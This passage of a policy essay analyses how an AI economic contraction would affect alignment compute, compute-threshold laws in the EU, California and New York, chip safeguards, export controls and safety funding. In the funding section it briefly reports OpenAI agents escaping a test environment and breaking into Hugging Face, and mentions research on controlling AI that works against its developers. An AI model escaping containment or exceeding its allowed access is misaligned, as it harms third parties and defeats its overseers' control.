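| Boom | Year 3 | Year 4 | 3 + 1 × 10 = 13 |
| Capabilities at half speed | Year 6 | Year 8 | 6 + 2 × 10 = 26 |
| Scarce compute, so AI only triples the pace | Year 6 | Year 8 | 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Human research also at half speed until year 6 | Year 6 | Year 8 | 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 |

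The slowdown doubles the work done if AI researchers get all the compute they need. If they don't, the extra years help much less, and if human researchers are lost as well, the problem remains unsolved.

How much compute alignment research would get depends on the kind of contraction. In the earlier electricity example, a chip had to earn $13,314 a year to cover its costs, so 10,000 chips for automated alignment research would cost about $133 million a year. If a bust halved rents, they would cost $67 million, and an outside group with cash could afford more of them. If supply-chain degradation doubled rents, they would cost $266 million. Chips used for alignment research also earn nothing from customers, so a lab that needs money has a reason to switch them to paid work, and outsiders would struggle to notice. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities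 and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, according to Bot Mutiny.

A lab that relies on automated alignment research could reduce this risk by paying in advance for chips that it can't sell or reassign. Without such a commitment, the plan depends on compute staying plentiful when customers and capabilities researchers want it most.

### Research that needs little compute

A shortage of chips would hardly affect some alignment research. Theorists need almost no compute, and researchers can study how small models work internally on a single machine. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data needed little more than public data and an AI system to write the code.

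Such work may miss problems that appear only in the most capable models. A slowdown would make findings from older models more likely to hold for the newest ones, because the gap in capability would be smaller. Based on the figures in the first table, the frontier model can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as a model one year behind can when compute grows fourfold a year, but only 1.8 times as long when compute doubles each year. This benefit depends on developers continuing to release open models, which some might stop doing when money is short.

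Alignment research that uses little compute can continue without economic growth, as long as the economy doesn't collapse and someone keeps paying the researchers. It is also the safest choice for a donor who expects a chip shortage, though nobody knows whether it can solve alignment by itself.

### Whether growth would return with a jump

Critics of pauses in AI development warn that chips and ideas would pile up during a slowdown. Once money or electricity became available again, labs could use those chips and ideas all at once, and capabilities could jump suddenly. Safety researchers would then face a far more capable model without having studied the ones in between.

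This argument has some merit. If chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the same money would buy almost four times as much compute after four years. AI researchers could also use the slow years to think of experiments that their labs could not yet afford.

But many ideas can't be stored this way. Erdil points out that most important advances in AI software seem to need experimental compute to discover and to work only at large scale, so a lab without enough chips would not find them. Chips would not pile up much either if falling demand led chipmakers to cancel new designs and factories. Epoch AI's lead times would also apply to the recovery, and investors would again pay for one stage at a time.

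The Whitfill model gives a rough estimate of the jump. If a lab suddenly had ten times the training compute and the same algorithms, its models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454), which is around ten months of progress at the pace in the table's first row. If the lab also had a stock of new ideas worth a tenfold gain in efficiency, and they all worked, the jump would be about 8-fold, or 20 months of progress.

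Even after such a jump, capabilities would probably remain below the level they would have reached without the slowdown. Three years of fourfold annual growth multiply compute by 64, while three years of flat spending multiply it by 2.7. To catch up at once, a lab would need 23 times its old budget and a supplier able to deliver the chips. The slowdown would still have gained time, though less than the slowdown itself lasted. Researchers working on theory could use all of the time gained, while those who learn by testing each new generation of models would have fewer generations to test.

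The risk of a jump is lowest after supply-chain degradation, because there would be few unused chips and the factories would take years to recover. It is higher after a bust, because a company with cash could have bought many chips cheaply during the downturn. Energy rationing could leave the most compute in reserve, since idle but working chips could restart within days of the power coming back. A government that rationed electricity could limit the jump by restoring power to large training sites in stages and requiring labs to test new models at each stage.

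## Rules based on computing power when computing power stops growing

Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is before it exists, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much compute training will take. Most laws on frontier AI therefore use a compute threshold to decide who has special duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. This compromise works as long as a dangerous model needs more compute than the threshold. Rising budgets have helped, because each generation of leading models has used far more compute than the last.

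### Why regulators chose compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A large training run is easy to detect because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an idea. Computing operations can be counted, so a law can set a numerical threshold.

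Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that officials could also trace new chips by watching the few factories that make them. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the burden on industry is small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

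Regulators still rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check these figures. Cloud companies' billing records could already support such checks, at least for rented chips.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this threshold, according to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's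 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives developers' duties in full. Any developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish basic facts about each new one, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state,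 normally every three months, on the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). An amendment replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

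| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for extra duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who can move the compute threshold | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

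Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It will also require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, which the other two states do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

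So far the main complaint about the EU's computing-power threshold is that it is too low. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise it to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. In an economic contraction, the threshold would instead be too high.

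### How a dangerous model gets under the line

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and better methods cut the compute it needs 3.5-fold every year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. After one year it would take about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations. After two years it would take about 8 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Californian and the EU line. It would fall below the EU line after about 22 months. Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for algorithmic progress, at which rates this would take between 7 and 25 months.

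Rising budgets make this problem harder to see because they keep leading labs' newest models well above the compute threshold. A lab whose training runs grow fourfold a year will use 16 times as much compute in two years. The models that fall below the threshold come from developers with less compute, and their abilities are about two years behind the leaders'. Regulators may still miss something dangerous, but they see the most capable models first.

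Flat or falling budgets change that. In the next table, a lab trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and another from scratch two years later. The third column shows how much compute it would take to match the new model's abilities using today's methods.

| Lab's training compute | Operations in two years | Equivalent with today's methods | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
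|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples each year | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | Yes | Yes |
| Stays flat | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |
| Halves each year | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes |

The lab in the last row has lost three-quarters of its training compute, yet its new model is more capable than its old one and falls outside California's definition of a frontier model. If the model caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage but not require the lab to report it.

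Training runs would fall below the threshold only in a severe contraction. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so a lab would have to cut its spending by roughly a quarter every year before its training runs shrank. A lab short of chips would probably improve an existing model, and California counts the compute from the original training run, so the model would stay above the threshold. The gap in coverage is widest for a new developer that starts from nothing with the latest methods.

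*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also raises a more general reply, that algorithmic progress may slow when compute growth does. In the Whitfill model, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithms would eventually improve 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. The compute needed for the capability in the example would then take 3.7 years to fall below the EU threshold instead of 1.8.

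The reply is weaker if computing power stops growing suddenly, because progress would still fade only gradually. If the rate of progress took two and a half years to halve, as in the earlier example, the capability would fall under the EU threshold after 2.7 years, a delay of less than a year. Automated AI researchers running on existing chips could shorten that delay.

A lab that can't afford larger training runs can also let a finished model work longer on each problem. A bust could encourage this because it would make existing chips cheap to rent. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that all count training compute and none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds a useful first screen for capable models, which seems right, but a screen at the training stage can't detect abilities that a model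 gains later.

### When a developer's revenue falls

The revenue threshold in the state laws is tied more directly to the economy. Suppose a Californian lab that has trained frontier models earns $700 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028. It keeps its extra duties through 2028 because the law uses the previous year's revenue. On 1 January 2029 it drops to the lower tier and no longer needs to keep a plan for catastrophic risks or publish summaries of its risk assessments. Its models are as capable as before, and it has probably laid off some of the people who monitored them.

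The biggest labs are unlikely to fall outside the rule this way. Anthropic spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing, and a company spending that much would have to lose nearly all its customers before its revenue fell below $500 million. The rule is more likely to stop covering smaller developers, or a large lab that has already collapsed.

If a large technology company buys the lab, the extra duties apply again because affiliates' revenue counts. A buyer who takes only the model's weights at a bankruptcy sale might have no duties at all, because California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A court could decide otherwise, particularly if the buyer trained the model further.

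The EU sets no revenue threshold, and its maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a smaller company. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies when turnover is below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15% of a year's sales.

New York's law makes large developers share the cost of the office that administers it. This protects the office from cuts to the state budget but makes its funding depend on the finances of a few companies. If six companies paid equal shares and two of them fell below the revenue threshold, the other four would each have to pay 50% more.

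### Safeguards inside new chips

Some proposals would build the rules into the hardware. A chip could report its location, or count its operations and stop when it reached a licensed limit. Ansari describes a design in which 10,000 small security blocks on each chip use up an allowance as the chip works. The blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area, so they might cost little to make. But no working prototype of such metering exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the safeguarded chips would need four more years to spread widely enough.

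Those last four years depend on how fast operators buy new chips. Suppose every chip lasts five years and all new chips carry the safeguard from now on. After two years, the two newest of the five age groups have it. If shipments double each year, the groups are in the ratio 16:8:4:2:1 from newest to oldest, so 77% of the chips in use have the safeguard. That share is 40% if shipments are flat and about 10% if they halve each year.

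| Yearly shipments | Chips with the safeguard after two years | After four years | Share of computing power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 77% | 97% | 86% |
| Flat | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| Halve | 10% | 48% | 18% |

The last column assumes that each year's chips are 1.3 times as powerful as the previous year's. All the figures assume that the shipment pattern has lasted five years. If shipments doubled until the safeguard arrived and only then began to halve, 30% of chips would have it after two years instead of 10%. If a shortage made operators keep their chips for eight years, the safeguard would spread more slowly, and its two-year share under flat shipments would fall from 40% to 25%.

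Even with fast growth, the safeguard takes time to become effective. If 77% of an installed base of 20 million chips have it, about 4.5 million don't, and a frontier training run needs only hundreds of thousands. In a boom, those older chips soon wear out or become outdated, but in a long chip shortage they might remain the main source of computing power. The plan can work without growth, since steady replacement would reach every chip in five years, but only if factories keep making chips.

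A government that expected a shortage could look for safeguards that work on existing chips. H100s already contain counters that track operations, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option. It is also the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for finding faults and software can access them. Adapted counters might suit domestic rules for cooperative cloud companies, but a treaty between rivals would need safeguards that are harder to tamper with.

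### Export controls when chips are scarce

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Ansari points out that such controls rely on officials being able to tell who uses a chip after its sale, catch shipments that go through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power online. The controls do not give officials these abilities.

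Growth in the world's stock of chips partly offsets leaks in export controls. If smugglers deliver 200,000 chips when the world has 20 million, they have moved 1% of the total. If the stock triples each year, those chips are only about 0.1% of it two years later. If the stock stops growing, they remain 1%, and better methods let their owner do more with them. Controls that deny a rival the newest chips also achieve less when those chips are hardly better than the old ones.

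A shortage would also make smuggling more profitable. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 where sales are legal and $45,000 where they are banned, and a smuggler spends $10,000 per chip on transport, false papers and bribes. The smuggler makes $5,000 on each chip. If a shortage doubles both prices and the smuggler's costs stay the same, the profit rises to $20,000. If an investment bust halved both prices, the smuggler would lose $2,500 per chip, which might stop the trade, at least until prices recovered.

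Scarcity also helps the authorities in some ways. With fewer new chips to track, officials could follow each shipment more closely. Belfield suggests that governments could make access to the latest chips conditional on accepting safety regulation. That offer would be worth more to a country with worn-out chips and no other supplier.

Rules based on computing power would be hard to enforce if every major power made its own chips. Barnett calls today's concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" because inspectors need to watch so few places. But this concentration also makes the supply fragile, and a government that has been through a shortage has good reason to want factories at home. Chipmakers learned the danger of relying on one source from the helium shortage of 2026. If the United States, China, Japan and Europe each built a complete supply chain, none of them could cut off the others,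 and a treaty would need inspectors in all four.

Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Losing the Taiwanese factories would therefore probably bring years of scarce chips and strong control over the remaining suppliers, after which control would become much harder. Barnett recommends selling chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept later inspections. But this policy would keep the world dependent on a few factories, so a single war or accident could again cut off the supply.

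Barnett worries that states expecting a ban on advanced AI would stockpile chips beforehand. A state that feared a shortage would also stockpile them, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether the chips were spares or meant for a secret training run.

### Chips from bankrupt owners

Barnett proposes limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres, so that chips stay where governments can monitor them. A bust would create another source of chips, because the assets of failed data-centre companies would be sold to raise money for creditors. A rule that covers only manufacturers' sales would not stop small buyers from buying these chips.

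Chips could be cheap enough for almost any company to buy. In the earlier bankruptcy example, a chip sold for about $12,200, including its share of the equipment and building, so 16 would cost less than $200,000. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight plans for international agreements, would begin to regulate clusters at 16 H100s.

Most chips would probably stay together, because they are worth more installed in a working data centre than removed from it. Scattered chips would more likely come from sites that close for good, perhaps because they never got a grid connection or are too far from their customers. American export rules cover used chips as well as new ones, but officials would find thousands of small domestic sales hard to track.

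A government could require sellers to register every buyer and to offer large lots to approved data centres first. This would exclude some bidders, which could lower the sale price. If the price fell by a tenth, the lenders to a site with 100,000 chips would lose about $122 million, or 2% of the site's original $6 billion cost. Lenders would charge a little more for future loans, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of knowing where the chips went. The rule has to exist before the bust, since courts may approve sales faster than legislatures can act.

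### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for an outdated compute threshold is to regulate models by what they can do. The EU Act already allows this, and capability tests work the same way whether compute is growing or shrinking. But skilled testers have to be paid, and they can usually assess a model only once it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of, and gives this as one reason to prefer compute thresholds. EU researchers have also proposed measuring a model's reach, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That could bring many more companies under the rules and would still miss a dangerous model with few users.

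A threshold based on spending would remove the problem with the revenue threshold. New York's original test used total spending to date, which can't fall, so no developer would have left the upper tier in a bust. But the amount of compute a developer could use before reaching a spending threshold would change with prices. If chip rents halved, it could use twice as much before reaching $100 million. A simpler change would be to keep a developer in the upper tier for as long as it holds a frontier model, whatever it earns. Companies already short of cash would bear the cost, and some might sell or close sooner as a result.

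Regular revision would keep a compute threshold useful if officials were willing to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime* proposes giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when better algorithms or chips make this necessary, which it can do without a full new law. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

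To keep pace with 3.5-fold annual progress, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to about 8 × 10²³ operations within two years. The rule would then cover many small developers with harmless models, and companies could no longer plan around a fixed number. An international ban would weaken in the same way. The four agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* that name a limit would prohibit training above levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Barnett thinks governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict research into better methods. Enforcing that could require regular interviews with researchers, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

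Registering existing chips would help in every kind of contraction. It would make smuggling and bankruptcy sales easier to trace, and a list of chips stays accurate for longer when the number in use has stopped growing. Governments would need inspectors and a way to handle military data centres, which they may refuse to open to rivals. The best time to start is while most computing power is still in a few large sites, because widely scattered chips are very hard to bring back under control.

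Regulators can also use electricity to monitor and control computing. Utilities already meter large sites, and infrared cameras can find undeclared ones by their heat. Energy scarcity would give regulators more leverage, because a government that rations power must decide which data centres get it and could require them to report their training runs in return. If chips stopped improving, officials could also estimate operations from power use more reliably, because the energy per operation would stay about the same.

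However, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Scarcity would also give operators a reason to build their own generators and leave the grid, where utilities could no longer meter them. Meters also work only for large sites. At 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling, a 100,000-chip data centre draws 150 megawatts and is easy to notice, but a 16-chip cluster draws 24 kilowatts, about as much as a small workshop.

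## Who pays for safety work and what happens when the money shrinks

AI labs, a small group of donors and a few governments pay the people who test models, watch for misuse and study alignment. This work needs continuous funding, unlike a compute threshold, which stays in the law whatever happens to the economy. The labs and donors depend on what investors think AI companies are worth, so an AI investment bust could shrink most of the field's income at once.

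### Who pays now

AI labs probably spend the most on safety work, though they publish little about their spending. In one of the few published figures, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its figures as a snapshot, which the company would expect to change if labs agreed to slow down together. Labs would be difficult to compare because they have no standard way to separate safety work from capability work. Westover and Sheffield propose one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), but they think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact test and would count doubtful cases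 as capability work.

Anthropic's computing bill for July to September was almost $10 billion. If half of that paid for research, and the July week was typical, 6% of the research half would be about $300 million in three months. The main AI safety donors gave roughly $550 million in all of 2025, and that total counts some money twice because they fund one another.

About $400 million of the donors' total came from Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. When OpenAI's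 agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that one Redwood scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025.

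The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. Safety is only one of its causes. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its programme on "AI resilience", according to the Associated Press (2026).

Government institutes have less money. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, and the US Congress gave the American institute $10 million for 2024. A recession can reduce these budgets by cutting tax revenue, but a fall in share prices doesn't reduce them directly. Berger says the institutes already struggle to keep their staff.

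| Source | Known amount | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | About 6% of Anthropic's research compute, for one week | Lost sales or funding |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million for AI safety in 2025 | A fall in its founders' wealth |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in 2026, for all causes | A fall in OpenAI's value |
| Anthropic's charitable fund | $74 billion in shares, with no timetable for spending it | A fall in Anthropic's share price |
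| Government institutes | £100 million (Britain, at the start) | Lost tax revenue or a change of policy |

### What Anthropic's filing promises

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This duty gives directors a legal defense for continuing to spend on safety in a slump, but it doesn't set a minimum budget. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing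 to pay for safety.

Anthropic looks well protected against a short bust. By Mowshowitz's reading, it has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for more than three years of computing at the summer's rate of spending. But it has also committed to about $800 billion of future computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, but one that is still more than four times the company's cash.

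With long contracts like these, a moderate fall in sales can sharply reduce the money left for everything else. Suppose a lab has $50 billion in annual sales and owes $30 billion of it for compute, leaving $20 billion for staff and all other costs. If sales fall by 20%, to $40 billion, only $10 billion remains, half as much as before. That $10 billion has to cover safety researchers' salaries. The lab would still have the chips it is paying for, and with fewer customers some of them would be idle.

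### Donations that move with one share price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. At that closing price, Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion, $12 billion less than an estimate from four days earlier. The commitments amount to about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.64 billion.

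Roughly half of the $144 billion belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The rest is shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts, which are worth up to three times the pledge. The board may also give the fund another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in the company's value, starting at a share price of about $124.50. After the first such grant, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, so the fund's value would roughly double. A later fall in the company's value would shrink the fund just as quickly.

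Very little of this money can reach charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Nobody can count on a particular portion of the money going to AI safety, either. By October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

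The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values this at $112 billion at the sale price. The filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If the share price fell by 70%, the pledged shares would be worth 70% less, and the founders could also withdraw their pledges.

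### What a 70% fall would leave

Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of the coming money before Anthropic's share sale. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) counts $220 billion at the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. Paying out 10% of that $370 billion in a year would give charities $37 billion.

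These valuations change quickly. In January, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at $130 billion. Ransohoff's figure four months later was almost 70% higher. If both companies lost 70% of their value, the total would fall to $111 billion and the yearly payout for all causes to about $11 billion.

The payout rate is just as uncertain. Arcot (2026), in *Philanthropy's best kept secret*, reports that American foundations pay out about 7% on average, but 17 of the 40 largest averaged less than the 5% that the law normally requires. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich says that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. In the same discussion, Berger calls 10% "not a crazy assumption" for these donors. They may spend faster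 than earlier donors because someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to save the money for later.

| Share given away each year | From $370 billion | After a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 7% | $25.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $1.7 billion |

If a tenth of the $11.1 billion went to AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion a year, about twice what the main donors gave in 2025. It could therefore have more donor money after a severe crash than it has now. In the table's last row, a tenth would be only $170 million, and existing donors would probably give less too.

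Spending commitments made before the money arrives seem more dangerous than the level of funding itself. A research group with a budget of $10 million might expect $20 million next year and hire accordingly. If it gets $12 million, it has 20% more than before but must still cut four-fifths of the increase it committed to. It will break promises to new hires and may also lose experienced staff.

Something similar happened to Coefficient in 2022, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. In 2021 it had given $300 million to GiveWell's recommended charities, and it planned to give $500 million the next year. Share prices then fell, with Meta losing about 64% over 2022, and Coefficient reduced the plan to $350 million. The charities still got more than in 2021, but anyone who had budgeted for the original plan was 30% short.

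### The collapse of FTX

AI safety suddenly lost a large donor in 2022. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on the long-term future, including AI safety. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX went bankrupt the next day.

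Some charities also had to return money, because a bankrupt company's creditors can try to recover its recent gifts. Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million.

FTX is a good guide to what happens when grantees have planned around one fortune, although its customers had lost their money to fraud, and an ordinary fall in share prices would not bring demands for repayment. It also illustrates how an owner who has to sell during a crisis misses any recovery. The exchange had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million. If later share issues had halved that stake, it would still have been worth about $60 billion at Anthropic's valuation in November 2026.

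### The amount of safety work and its share

A smaller safety budget may matter less if labs cut capability spending by more. If safety spending fell by 30% and capability spending by 60%, the ratio of safety to capability spending would rise by 75% (0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75). A lab that used 6% of its research compute for safety, as Anthropic did in July, would then use 10%. The opposite cuts, 60% for safety and 30% for capabilities, would lower the ratio by 43%.

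Whether the amount of safety spending or its ratio to capability spending matters more depends on the job. The ratio is the better guide for testing, because a lab that releases half as many models can manage with fewer testers. The need to monitor existing models doesn't fall with capability spending, because customers and criminals keep using them. Basic alignment research also needs a certain amount of work whatever the labs spend, although slower capability growth gives researchers more years to do it.

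In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment team a fixed amount of compute, a fifth of what the company had secured by that July. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so that amount would have been 5% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after two. If the company's compute had shrunk instead, the team's share would have grown. The team doesn't seem to have received even the fixed amount, since Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

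*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its growing compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from customers increases safety work without changing when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research also delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's main case, shifting compute from customers to safety early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Rules that also cut capability research reduce the risk by at most one more percentage point.

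Those percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, including a regulator that can enforce the split. But the result is encouraging for a lab with long compute contracts in a bust. Lower customer demand would leave some of its chips idle, and safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost unless the lab rented them out.

### Whether companies cut safety first

Technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people in late 2022 and early 2023, including staff on several ethics and user safety teams. Microsoft's "ethics and society" team had about 30 people at its largest. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven, and the company closed it the following March while cutting 10,000 jobs, just under 5% of its staff. Microsoft was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI at the time and kept a separate office for responsible AI, so the closure reflected a choice about what to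 fund more than a shortage of money.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company laid off about half of its employees in a week and disbanded its small ethical AI team. But Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said his group had lost only about 15%. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the company's trust-and-safety workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by 30% by May 2023, whereas Musk said total staff had fallen by about 80%. Safety's share of the workforce had therefore probably risen, but responses to reports of hateful direct messages still took 75% longer. Musk also wanted looser moderation, so lack of money explains only part of these changes.

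Research on other industries gives better evidence about how a firm's finances affect safety. Nancy Rose (1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. An earlier study by Devra Golbe had found no reliable link between profits and accidents. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) used injury records from individual American workplaces and found that injuries rose when firms took on debt or lost cash, and fell when firms gained cash. Their case that money was the cause is stronger than Rose's because they looked at several sources of sudden gains and losses.

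Debt doesn't always make work more dangerous. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15% at companies bought by private equity firms, usually with a lot of borrowed money. This may be because a new owner who expects to sell the company in several years cares less about the next quarter's profits.

Injury records can also be misleading in a recession. Jan Boone and Jan van Ours (2006) compared 16 rich countries and found that reported accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accidents did not. The most likely explanation is that workers afraid of losing their jobs reported fewer minor injuries. AI lab employees might also underreport incidents for this reason, so a drop in reported incidents during a downturn would be poor evidence that the models had become safer.

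When airlines and factories cut safety spending, they see the results in crashes and injuries. A lab that cuts alignment research may see no effect for years, which makes the research easier to cut. Large labs with plenty of cash could well protect their safety teams through a short bust. The evidence is more worrying for smaller, indebted labs.

### Todd's warning about a crash

Todd (2024), *AI stocks could crash*, describes many of these risks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated from market prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. Many AI safety donors own AI shares, and their other investments would probably fall at the same time, so their capital might halve. Todd expected less damage than the field suffered in 2023, after FTX collapsed, but donors have become much more closely tied to AI shares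 since then.

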